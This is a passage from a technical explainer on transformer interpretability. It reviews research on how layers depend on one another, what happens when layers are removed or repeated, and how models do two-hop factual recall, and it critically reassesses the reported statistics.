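| Run both layers on $h$ in parallel | $h+g_1+g_2$ | $-\delta_{12}$ |
| Swap the layers | $h+g_1+g_2+\delta_{21}$ | $\delta_{21}-\delta_{12}$ |

Running two layers in parallel removes only the dependence between them. Skipping a layer is a less specific test because it also removes that layer's own contribution. If swapping the two layers does no harm, that could mean that neither affects the other, or that they affect each other equally.

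A non-zero $\delta_{12}$ isn't necessarily a step in a computation. If layer 2 amplifies whatever layer 1 wrote by 10%, $\delta_{12}=0.1\,g_1(h)$, and if it erases 10%, $\delta_{12}=-0.1\,g_1(h)$. Normalisation also creates dependence, because whenever layer 1 increases the norm of the stream vector, normalisation shrinks every older signal in layer 2's input.

### Removing and reordering layers

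In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie interpreted a residual network for images as a collection of many paths, most of them short, because a signal can either pass through each layer or bypass it through the skip connection. A network with 32 layers has $2^{32}$ such paths, and removing any one layer leaves half of them intact.

Language models also tolerate some rearrangement of their layers. Sun and colleagues skipped and reordered layers in *Transformer Layers as Painters* and found that the first and last layers are distinct while the middle layers share a representation space, as Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that removing or reordering many of the layers lowers accuracy only slightly. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*,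 cite this result as evidence against a brittle pipeline of stages.

How much a removal costs depends heavily on where it is. Kim and Lim removed blocks of consecutive layers and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. These are some of their results for blocks of four layers:

| Model | Original perplexity | Early block removed | Later block removed |
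|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (24 layers) | 26.1 | 7,915 (layers 1–4) | 97 (layers 19–22) |
| Pythia-2.8B (32 layers) | 22.0 | 1,119 (layers 2–5) | 48 (layers 10–13) |
| Pythia-6.9B (32 layers) | 19.3 | 8,146 (layers 3–6) | 39 (layers 26–29) |
| OLMo-1B (16 layers) | 24.4 | 2,866 (layers 1–4) | 174 (layers 7–10) |
| Amber-7B (32 layers) | 11.0 | 41 (layers 3–6) | 50 (layers 26–29) |

In the Pythia and OLMo models, removing early layers does far more damage than removing later ones. Amber-7B doesn't show this difference, so the pattern isn't universal. Even in the mild cases, a rise in perplexity from 19.3 to 39 means that the typical probability of the correct token has halved.

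*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tests dependence more directly, by intervening on layers and measuring the effect on later ones. It concludes that layers in the second half of the models do not build further on results computed earlier. The models also didn't use more depth for more complex inputs. When the researchers fitted a linear map between two models with different numbers of layers, layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 16 of a 32-layer model would resemble layer 8 of a 16-layer model. This suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers instead of adding steps.

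This is the best evidence for the refinement account, but it mainly concerns the second half of the stack. Tests on ordinary text can also miss a step that few tokens need. If removing a layer raises the loss by 2 nats on the 1% of tokens that require a second lookup and has no effect on the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.02 nats. To find out whether two-hop questions depend on a layer, we have to remove the layer and measure the loss on those questions.

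### Effects that need several layers at once

Pairs of layers can't show whether a computation needs three layers or more. Kim and Lim therefore extend $\delta$ to larger sets. Let $F^S(h)$ be the result of running only the layers in the set $S$, in their normal order. For a set $T$ of layers, the connected component is

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,F^S(h)$$

For two layers this is $F^{\{1,2\}}-F^{\{1\}}-F^{\{2\}}+h$, which equals $\delta_{12}$. In the numerical example it is $4-3-1+1=1$. For three layers, the sum simplifies to four versions of what layer 3 writes:

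$$U_{\{1,2,3\}} = g_3(F^{\{1,2\}}) - g_3(F^{\{1\}}) - g_3(F^{\{2\}}) + g_3(h)$$

Suppose layer 1 writes a signal $a=1$, layer 2 independently writes a signal $b=1$, and layer 3 reads both. The connected component depends on how layer 3 combines them:

| What layer 3 writes | Neither signal | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | Both | Connected component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
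| $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(1,\,a+b)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The connected component is zero for addition because layer 3 responds to each signal separately. In the second row, layer 3 needs both signals, the kind of joint computation Kim and Lim are looking for. In the last row, either signal is enough, but the connected component is just as large as in the second. Kim and Lim use only its length, so a high value can mean either that both earlier layers are needed or that one is enough.

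They divide the length of $U_T$ by the length of what the last layer in the set actually writes. The ratio isn't a percentage and can exceed 1, because $U_T$ combines several hypothetical writes with the actual one.

Kim and Lim computed this ratio for every run of two to six consecutive layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, and compared the final model with the earliest available checkpoint. It rose in all 35 combinations of model and set size. The averages for two of the models were:

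| Layers in the set | Pythia-6.9B, start | Pythia-6.9B, end | Amber-7B, start | Amber-7B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the ratios began to rise only after 2.1 billion training tokens. Wang found widespread coupling between the heads of Pythia-160m by about the same point, though both studies used only a few checkpoints. In Pythia-410M, joint effects gradually concentrated in a band of fairly early layers. That fits both the damage from removing early blocks and the finding that later layers build little on earlier results.

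The rise over training is convincing, but the high values for five and six layers may not mean that the model performs computations with five or six steps. The sum for $k$ layers contains $2^{k-1}$ versions of the last layer's write, half added and half subtracted. If each version differs from a common value by an unrelated amount of relative size $\epsilon$, the common value cancels and the deviations add up to about $\epsilon\sqrt{2^{k-1}}$. With $\epsilon=0.25$, this gives 0.50, 0.71, 1.00 and 1.41 for sets of three to six layers, close to the measured values for Pythia-6.9B. A trained layer that responds erratically when some earlier layers are missing would therefore produce the same values. Amber-7B doesn't show this pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation for every model.

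### Deleting the joint effect

To test whether the model uses these joint effects, Kim and Lim subtracted $U_T$ from the stream just after the last layer of the set and ran the remaining layers normally. For two layers, this is exactly the same as running them in parallel. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Removing the joint effect did more harm in all 35 combinations, by very different margins:

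| Model and number of layers | Rise in perplexity, joint effect deleted | Rise in perplexity, random vector deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, 2 | 6.6× | 3.0× |
| Pythia-6.9B, 3 | 809× | 2.0× |
| Pythia-6.9B, 6 | 1,253× | 898× |
| OLMo-1B, 2 | 218× | 18.6× |
| Amber-7B, 2 | 2.3× | 1.20× |
| Amber-7B, 4 | 1.1× | 1.04× |

The 35 results are impressively consistent, but they aren't independent, since five of the seven models come from one family and the sets overlap. The control is also weak because, as with edits to single connections, much of a random vector falls in directions that later layers hardly use. A stricter control would subtract the joint effect measured on a different token, rescaled to the same length. If that did as much harm as subtracting the token's own joint effect, the damage would come from disturbing important directions in general rather than from losing a particular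 joint computation.

The method is also limited by the number of partial runs it requires, which is $2^k$ for a set of $k$ layers, or 64 for six layers. Kim and Lim tested only neighbouring layers, so their test would miss a bridge entity that layer 10 writes and layer 20 reads. Removing layers also gives the remaining ones inputs that they never receive in normal use.

Path patching can test a particular pair of layers, and it avoids most of this because it leaves every layer in place. If layer 20 writes the same thing on a given prompt with and without layer 10's contribution to its input, then layer 20 doesn't directly depend on layer 10 for that prompt.

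### Similar layers and redundant ones

People often shrink a model by removing layers whose representations resemble those of neighbouring layers, assuming that these layers do redundant work. Kim and Lim checked this with CKA, a measure of how closely the similarities between tokens in one layer match those in another. In all seven models, layers with more similar representations tended to depend less on each other, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66.

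Similarity nevertheless did not reliably predict which layers could be removed with little harm. In the Pythia models, choosing blocks to remove by high similarity or by low dependence usually gave comparable results. But in Amber-7B, removing the four-layer block with the most similar representations raised perplexity to 49.9, compared with 34.8 for the block with the least similar representations.

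A layer can add a small signal that a later step may need, such as "Peru", without changing the overall pattern of similarities much. A layer can also matter a great deal without depending on its neighbours. If it looks up a fact from the original token alone, its $\delta$ with the previous layer may be near zero, but removing the layer still loses the fact.

### Running a block of layers twice

We can repeat layers instead of removing them. In 2024, David Ng, who publishes as dnhkng, copied seven middle layers of a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B so that the stream passed through them twice. He changed no weights, and the resulting model took first place on a public leaderboard of open models. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, he writes that repeating a single layer "does nothing" and that only blocks of about seven layers work. He takes this as a sign that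 training forms circuits that work only when they stay whole.

The model card for *RYS XLarge*, the model with the repeated block, lists an average improvement of 2.6% over six benchmarks. The gain was 17.7% on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, and 8.2% on hard mathematics, but only 0.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Instruction following got 2.1% worse. Ng used other questions, on mathematics and emotional intelligence, to choose which block to repeat, so he didn't tune it to the leaderboard.

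His later results contradict the claim about single layers. For *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng tested every contiguous block in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, along with thousands of more complicated arrangements. He searched with 16 mathematics questions and 16 emotional-intelligence scenarios, then tested 397 of the candidates again on 120 questions and 139 scenarios:

| Layers repeated | Change in mathematics score | Change in emotional-intelligence score |
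|---|---|---|
| 33 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31–33 | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30–34 | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26–33 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gave 94% of the emotional-intelligence gain from repeating eight layers. If a circuit worked only as a whole, repeating one of its layers should not have given most of the gain. Ng interprets the results as evidence of a small core circuit around layers 30–34, but a gain from a single layer also fits the refinement account.

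The two question sets also gave different results. In the search, repeating a single layer never raised the emotional-intelligence score by more than 0.013, but on the larger set, repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095. The largest combined gain for any arrangement fell from 0.24 in the search to 0.13 in the retest. The choice of questions may explain some of that drop, but we should expect such a drop after picking the best of thousands of candidates on 32 items.

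### How well the gains replicate

Other people have reproduced gains from repetition, though not consistently. xlayn's *LLM Circuit Finder* reports that repeating three layers of Qwen2.5-32B improved reasoning by 17%, and that repeating layers 12–14 of Devstral-24B raised its score on a logical-deduction test from 0.22 to 0.76. A score of 0.22 is low for a model of that size, so the second gain may partly reflect answers from the original model that the scorer couldn't read.

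Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, predicts which blocks to repeat from statistics of the stream. On a benchmark of 250 questions, repetition helped small models and hurt larger ones:

| Model | Normal accuracy | With repeated block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8% | 47.2% |
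| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% |

At an accuracy of 50%, a score on 250 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. The 0.4-point gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B amounts to one question. Only the change for TinyLlama is clearly larger than chance variation, so the claim that the benefit disappears above 3 billion parameters has little evidence to support it. Ng's gains on models with 27 and 72 billion parameters are also evidence against it.

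Panuganti reports a much larger effect on a separate reasoning probe, where repeating a block raised Mistral-7B's score from 29.4% to 70.6%. The probe probably had 17 questions, because these scores equal 5/17 and 12/17 and its other scores are also multiples of 1/17. Repeating a slightly longer block lowered the score by 5.9 points, or one question. A difference of one question can't establish Panuganti's conclusion that the boundaries of these circuits are exact to within a layer.

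Lys and colleagues got worse results from plain repetition. They ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B three times and tried every start and end layer on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense pronoun resolution. Every version did worse than the normal model, and some fell almost to chance. They then tried averaging the stream from before the extra passes with the results of those passes:

$$\hat h^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}$$

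Here $h^{(0)}$ is the stream from the normal run and $h^{(i)}$ is the result of extra pass $i$. With this averaging, accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 68.75% to 69.53%, with a standard error of 1.3 points, for the block that did best on that same test. When the same block was used on other benchmarks, the two Gemma models had similarly small gains, nearly all within the error bars, and Llama 3 8B had mixed results. Random noise of the same size usually did slightly worse than the averaged passes.

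The reported locations vary too. Lys and colleagues found the best blocks at about 40–60% of the model's depth. *From Growing to Looping* (2026), which trained models further with a repeated block, also found that middle blocks worked best. Panuganti's predicted blocks are in the first quarter of the model or at its end. *Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (2026) found that repetition also helped a vision model classify marine species, but calls the mechanism unclear. These results are hard to reconcile with one reasoning circuit in a fixed place, although different models could have different circuits.

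### A circuit run twice or a little more refinement

Westerhoff and colleagues provide the most careful evidence on what repetition does. They tried repeating and skipping every contiguous block of layers in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B and tested each change on part of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy collapsed for blocks that crossed layer 6. Skipping layers after about layer 25 made little difference, and repeating layers 18–22 gave the largest improvement. The same boundaries appeared when they compared the predictions the stream would produce at each layer, so repetition does the least harm where a block's output resembles its input.

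They then searched for a separate sequence of skipped and repeated layers for each of 10,000 mathematics problems, in six models. Qwen3-8B answered 48.2% of the easiest problems correctly when run normally, and the search found a sequence that gave the correct answer for 88.5% of them. In five of the six models, most of the problems with such a sequence had one shorter than the full stack of layers.

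These figures overstate what the model can do, because the search used the correct answers to recognise success. With enough attempts, some change will turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck. A fairer test uses separate validation problems to pick one sequence for each difficulty level, then applies it to every new problem at that level. For Qwen3-8B on the easiest problems, this gave 48.2%, the same as the normal run.

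Altering the sequence of layers clearly helped only Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy on the second-hardest level rose from 16.6% to 33.5%. The normal model often hit the 50-token limit before reaching its answer, while the altered model answered sooner. An earlier study by Li and colleagues trained a small network to choose a layer sequence for each question. Westerhoff and colleagues also attribute that network's gains to repaired answer formatting, and a single fixed sequence did better than the network.

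The altered sequences seem to offer more than random variation. Together, the five best fixed sequences solved 43% of test problems, compared with 37% for five randomly sampled answers from the normal model. But working sequences were about 1.5 times as common for wrong answers that were already close to the correct one. And when a working sequence had several edits, undoing one of them broke it in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. Small changes to an answer that the model had nearly reached would explain both findings better than a second complete round of reasoning.

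Extra refinement is therefore the better-supported explanation for most of the gains, although Ng's results on multi-step problems leave room for something more. A simple control could help separate the two. If a block writes $g(h)$ on its first pass, the stream after two passes is

$$h + g(h) + g\big(h+g(h)\big) = h + 2g(h) + \Big[g\big(h+g(h)\big)-g(h)\Big]$$

Only the part in square brackets depends on the block receiving its own output. The rest is the same as running the block once and doubling its write. Doubling the write also makes the block's signals easier to read in a stream that grows with depth. If it gives the same improvement as running the block twice, no circuit needed to run twice. The noise control that Lys and colleagues used doesn't rule out this explanation, because noise doesn't strengthen the block's own signals.

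If doubling doesn't help but a second pass does, the next thing to check is what the second pass reads. The stepwise account predicts the largest gains on questions where the first pass produced a needed result too late for the layers that use it. (Back-patching tests this by copying such a result to an earlier layer. Models trained to loop are a different case, because their layers have learned to receive their own output.)

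### Do neighbouring layers match in their strongest directions?

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, seem to contradict Kim and Lim. They computed how small changes in the stream before a layer affect the stream after it, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The result for each layer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian:

$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + R_\ell$$

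The identity $I$ comes from the skip connection, and $R_\ell$ is the effect of the layer itself. They took the 64 directions in which each layer's output responds most strongly, $U_\ell$, and the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive, $V_{\ell+1}$, and measured their overlap:

$$\frac{\|U_\ell^\top V_{\ell+1}\|_F^2}{64}$$

Two unrelated sets of directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream would score 64/4,096, or 0.016. Llama's average was also 0.016, or 0.019 when the skip connection was left out by using $R_\ell$ instead of $J_\ell$. OLMo started training at exactly the chance level and ended with an average of 0.060 for $R_\ell$, with higher scores of 0.09–0.15 in layers 6–14. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that neighbouring layers are at most weakly coordinated.

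Their measure shows whether layers are matched in their strongest directions, while Kim and Lim's $\delta_{12}$ includes any effect of one layer on the next. In the linear approximation, the effect that passes through both layers is $R_2R_1$, which generally isn't zero even when the directions overlap only by chance. For example, in Kim and Lim's models, the ratios for pairs of layers are about 0.3 to 0.4 even at random initialisation.

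The measure can also miss the narrow connections described earlier. One direction shared exactly between the two sets would add 1/64, or about 0.016, to the score, roughly doubling it from chance level. A signal outside the leading 64 directions would add nothing, however important it was.

The set-up excludes some kinds of dependence between layers. Fernando and Guitchounts gave each layer the stream at only one token position, so attention had no other tokens to read from. The connection between a previous-token head and an induction head therefore can't appear. They also averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts, which can cancel effects that have opposite signs on different inputs.

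Another experiment in the same study does show coordination across layers. In trained models, small changes to the first layer's input are confined to relatively few directions by the time they reach the last layer. By one measure, OLMo's combined Jacobian used about 55 of its 4,096 dimensions. When Fernando and Guitchounts moved each layer's Jacobian into its own random set of directions, without changing its internal structure, that number rose to 305. The narrowing therefore depends on how the layers' directions line up with one another. In Llama, the same change raised the number less, from 7 to about 17.

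They also describe a study by Aubry and colleagues (2025) that compared Jacobians without the skip connection in more than 30 models. That study found alignment across layers, and more aligned models scored better on benchmarks ($R^2=0.80$). Llama's near-chance result for $R_\ell$ remains hard to reconcile with this finding. But neither study measured whether a later layer needs a particular result from an earlier one, so a weak alignment score does not rule out a connection that path patching has found.

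## Finding whether one step finishes in time for the next

Even when a later layer generally depends on an earlier one, a particular result may be computed too late for the later layer to use. Two-hop questions are the usual test case because we know what the first lookup should produce.

Take the prompt "The currency of the country of Machu Picchu is". A model can look up Peru, the bridge entity, at the last token of "Machu Picchu", but it has to give its answer at the final "is". Suppose the MLP in layer $a$ writes "Peru" at "Machu Picchu", a head in layer $b$ copies it to "is", and the MLP in layer $c$ looks up Peru's currency there. A head reads only what earlier layers wrote, but an MLP can also read what the attention part of its own layer has just added. If $C$ is the last layer that stores currencies, the chain works only if

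$$a < b \le c \le C$$

In the earlier example, a 12-layer model looks up currencies in layers 6 to 9. If layer 5 writes "Peru" and a head in layer 7 copies it, the MLPs in layers 7 to 9 can look up the sol. If layer 9 writes "Peru", no head can copy it before layer 10, so the model fails even though it stores both facts. It also fails if layer 5 writes "Peru" but the first head that copies it is in layer 10.

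### Locating the two lookups

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for these stages in six models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question the model still answered correctly without the equivalent of "Imagine" or "the performer of". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it answered both single-hop questions correctly.

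Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) to see which entity a stream vector encodes. This method inserts the vector into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, this suggests that the vector encodes him. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at each layer in turn, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named the entity.

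The table gives the average first layer at which the bridge entity was decodable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and the average first layer at which the answer was decodable at the final token. The percentages are the share of questions for which each was decodable at any layer.

| Model (layers) | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, answered wrongly | Answer, answered correctly | Answer, answered wrongly |
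|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 9.1 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) | 17.5 (47%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 7.4 (48%) | 16.9 (71%) | 16.9 (33%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 11.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) | 17.2 (40%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 29.2 (57%) | 30.7 (86%) | 35.9 (50%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 4.9 (78%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (65%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 6.3 (61%) | 13.5 (77%) | 17.2 (52%) |

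On average, the bridge entity appears before the answer in every model. In four of the six models, it appears later on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right, though in LLaMA 2 7B the difference is only 0.2 layers. Each column averages over different questions, so the averages don't show which appears first on any single question.

Lateness also can't explain every failure, because the correct answer was decodable at the final token for a third to two thirds of the questions the model got wrong.

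To find the copying step, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the first hop to the final token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. They also looked directly for the bridge entity at the final token. At least one of these signs appeared on 71–97% of questions, mostly in the middle layers. In five of the six models it appeared earlier on wrongly answered questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, the average was layer 7.5 for wrong answers and 10.2 for correct ones. Perhaps the model sometimes copies information before the first lookup has finished. But the criterion was looser for wrong answers, where any change in the output counted, than for correct answers, where only changes that made the answer wrong counted. This could account for some of the difference.

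### Copying a late result to an earlier layer

If the second lookup fails because the bridge entity arrives too late, giving the model more layers should help. Back-patching provides the extra processing without any training. Biran and colleagues ran a prompt and recorded the stream vector for one token at one layer. They then ran the same prompt again with that vector inserted at the same token in an earlier layer, and the layers above the insertion point processed the late result.

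Patching the end of the first hop corrected 32–66% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and patching the final token corrected 36–62%. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the final token worked best when they moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones. That fits the idea that the lower layers hold facts the upper layers lack.

The rates are upper limits, because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. As with the searches over layer sequences, the researchers had to know the correct answer to recognise a success. A useful control would count how often some pair of layers produces a wrong answer of the same type, such as another musician's wife, chosen in advance.

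A genuine repair doesn't prove that the bridge entity was computed too late. A vector from a late layer is usually longer than the one it replaces, so back-patching also strengthens whatever the vector carries. The repair can also fail even when the entity was late, if the lower layers can't use the later encoding.

### Results that arrive weakly or not at all

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, separated these possibilities by dividing the failures into two groups. In one group, the model failed on a question but correctly answered another question that needed the same second lookup. For example, it might fail to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country but succeed for another Russian writer. In the other group, it failed whichever first hop led to the bridge entity. These are their results for the 32-layer Llama 3 8B Instruct, again with average first layers and the share of questions:

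| Outcome | Bridge at end of first hop | Bridge at final token | Answer at final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.3 (63%) | 13.2 (68%) | 18.8 (57%) |
| Fails, but works with another first hop | 6.0 (75%) | 9.8 (60%) | 20.7 (23%) |
| Fails with every first hop | 8.2 (49%) | 21.1 (18%) | 18.0 (18%) |

In the bottom row, the bridge entity rarely reaches the final token, and when it does, it arrives about eight layers later than on correctly answered questions. The first lookup happens only about two layers later, so most of the delay comes from copying. In the middle row, the bridge entity arrives early, but the answer still rarely appears. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal there is too weak to trigger the second lookup.

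The repair results fit this explanation. Back-patching worked better for the failures in the middle row, while copying the vector from the end of the first hop to the final token usually worked better for those in the bottom row. Trying both repairs on a failed question is therefore worthwhile, because success with each suggests a different fault.

They also tested whether the second lookup uses the bridge entity. For a question about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, they replaced "France" at the final token with "China" and checked whether the answer changed to the renminbi. These swaps succeeded 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", succeeded only about 55% of the time.

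A model can also favor the bridge entity over the correct answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" in Llama 2 7B. The correct answer is Leopold, but the model may answer Maria, the name of Mozart's mother. They compared three candidate answers on 568 questions about people. The correct answer ranked highest on 52.3% of them, the bridge entity on 42.4%, and the answer that skips the first hop (here, Mozart's own spouse, Constanze) on 5.3%.

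Because a token can't attend to later tokens, the stream at "mother" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "'s spouse is". The upper layers at "mother" therefore prepare "Maria" as a possible next word. In the failed cases, attention at the final token picks up this late signal around layer 28. The few remaining layers can still use it to promote "Leopold", but the signal promotes "Maria" directly and more strongly. If it adds 2 to the logit for "Leopold" and 3 to the logit for "Maria", the model ranks "Maria" higher unless the logit for "Leopold" was already more than 1 ahead.

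Yu and colleagues say their account partly agrees with that of Biran and colleagues. In both, the bridge entity reaches the final token too late for a full second lookup. In Yu and colleagues' account, however, the upper layers hold some of the knowledge needed for the second step, but the bridge entity outcompetes the answer. This could also explain why the correct answer is often decodable when the model gets the question wrong.

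Yu and colleagues added an attention step that lets a lower layer read the higher layers' vectors from a first pass, at any token so far, before the model runs again. With this step added at layer 6 of Llama 3 8B, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8%. On the Mozart question, the final token attended to layers 27–30 at "mother", as the explanation predicts. But they trained the new weights on the task and compared the result with the original model, so some of the gain may come from the training itself. Training an ordinary add-on of the same size on the same questions would show how much of the gain comes from training.

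### Facts stored only in the lower layers

A bridge entity can also arrive early and strongly enough at layers that don't store the second fact. The clearest evidence comes from small models whose entire training data the researchers controlled. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained 8-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. The main setting had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. All 40,000 facts appeared individually in training, but only 95% also appeared in two-hop combinations. The researchers could then test the model on unseen combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations, and on combinations of facts it had seen only individually.

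The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it answered at most 9.2% of questions of the first kind correctly. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On questions about facts it had seen only on their own, its accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues located the steps by patching in stream vectors from altered prompts. Layers 1 to 5 looked up the bridge entity and kept it at the position of the first relation, and layers 6 to 8 used it to look up the answer. The bridge entity was already decodable at layer 5 when grokking began, but its effect on the answer grew during grokking, so the model was mainly learning the second lookup.

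The model may eventually learn to chain facts because chaining requires less storage than memorising every combination. With 7.2 training combinations per fact, memorising everything means storing 38,000 facts and 273,600 combinations. Chaining needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or 76,000 in total. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, more combinations per fact and stronger weight decay both sped up grokking, while more data at the same ratio did not. With 18 combinations per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

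The same explanation accounts for the failure. If a fact never serves as the second step in training, training does not favor storing a copy of it in the upper layers. On these questions, layer 5 still held the correct bridge entity and the second relation, so the second lookup failed. Wang and colleagues inferred that the copy was missing and did not confirm this in the weights, but two further experiments support the inference. When the lower and upper halves of the model shared their weights, the model learned, slowly, to combine facts it had seen only individually. A model without shared weights also succeeded with such facts on a task that compares two entities, such as which of two people is older. In that task the model looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

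It is less certain how much this depends on grokking. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied models that share weights across layers and found that they followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking. When training included enough single facts and combinations, the models formed a transferable circuit without the long extra training, so a model that composes facts has not necessarily grokked.

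If a fact is missing from the upper layers, the model should fail with every first hop, as in the bottom row of Yao and colleagues' table. But in those models the bridge entity also rarely reached the final token, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

All of this assumes that the model resolves the hops in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues question that assumption for longer chains in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026). They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on two-, three- and four-hop questions that the models answered correctly. Among questions where both the answer and the first bridge entity were decodable in Llama 3 8B, the answer became decodable at an earlier layer on 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

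Liu and colleagues propose that the shallow MLP layers recall many related facts at once, at several tokens, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer. On this account, a chain of hops in the expected order is only the most common pattern. They also interpret back-patching differently, as strengthening the early recall of the answer instead of giving a second lookup more time.

The averages support the claim less well than the percentages do. Llama 3 8B with four hops was the only one of the six combinations of model and number of hops in which the answer came before the first bridge entity on average (layer 4.2 for the answer and 5.6 for the bridge). After the researchers filtered out the continuations least related to the question, those averages were nearly equal, at 5.8 and 5.9. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity came first on average, as usual, at layer 4.6, and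 the answer came at 10.1.

Decoding from shallow layers is also noisy, and Liu and colleagues warn that it can produce common names, such as countries, by chance. Looking for the first layer that succeeds makes this worse. If each layer independently produces the answer by chance 5% of the time, at least one of the first five layers will do so on 23% of questions. A model may also be able to guess a likely answer from the wording of the last hop alone. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording, but Liu and colleagues describe no such filter.

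Their causal test is more informative. They replaced single activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject of the question. In GPT-J, replacing shallow-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing them at the subject, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. Information about the subject thus reaches the end of the prompt early and affects the answer from there, at least in GPT-J, the weaker model. But the replaced activations could have carried the subject or a bridge entity instead of the answer.

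The accounts agree that models often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. In all of the studies of pretrained models, information about the bridge entity appears early where the prompt names the source entity, and the upper layers at the final token determine the answer. The accounts disagree about what the final token receives in between, and decoding alone can't resolve this.

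Swapping the bridge entity is a better test. Changing Peru to Japan should switch the answer from "sol" to "yen" if the model performs the second lookup, but leave it at "sol" if the model recalled the answer directly. The high success rates that Yao and colleagues report therefore favour a second lookup on two-hop questions, but they don't show what happens with four hops. Repeating the swap at each layer also shows how late the bridge entity can arrive and still be useful. The limit is the last layer at which inserting "Japan" at the final token still produces "yen".

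### How many layers a longer chain needs

A task with $k$ lookups doesn't always need $k$ layers. Independent lookups can run in parallel, as in the comparison task. A model can also memorise the answer to a common combination of lookups and retrieve it in one step. Even a chain where each lookup depends on the previous one can take far fewer than $k$ layers if all its links are in the prompt.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved this for a repeated version of the induction task. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. Take the text "decdbcaba". From the final "a", one hop leads to "b", two to "c", three to "d" and four to "e". A transformer can do all four hops in four layers:

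1. The first two layers work like an induction circuit. Every position finds where one hop leads, so the final "a" points to a "b", that "b" to a "c", that "c" to a "d", and that "d" to an "e".
2. In layer 3, every position reads the pointer stored at the position it points to. The final "a" now points two hops ahead, to "c", and that "c" points two hops ahead, to "e".
3. In layer 4, the final "a" reads the pointer stored at "c" and reaches "e", four hops ahead.

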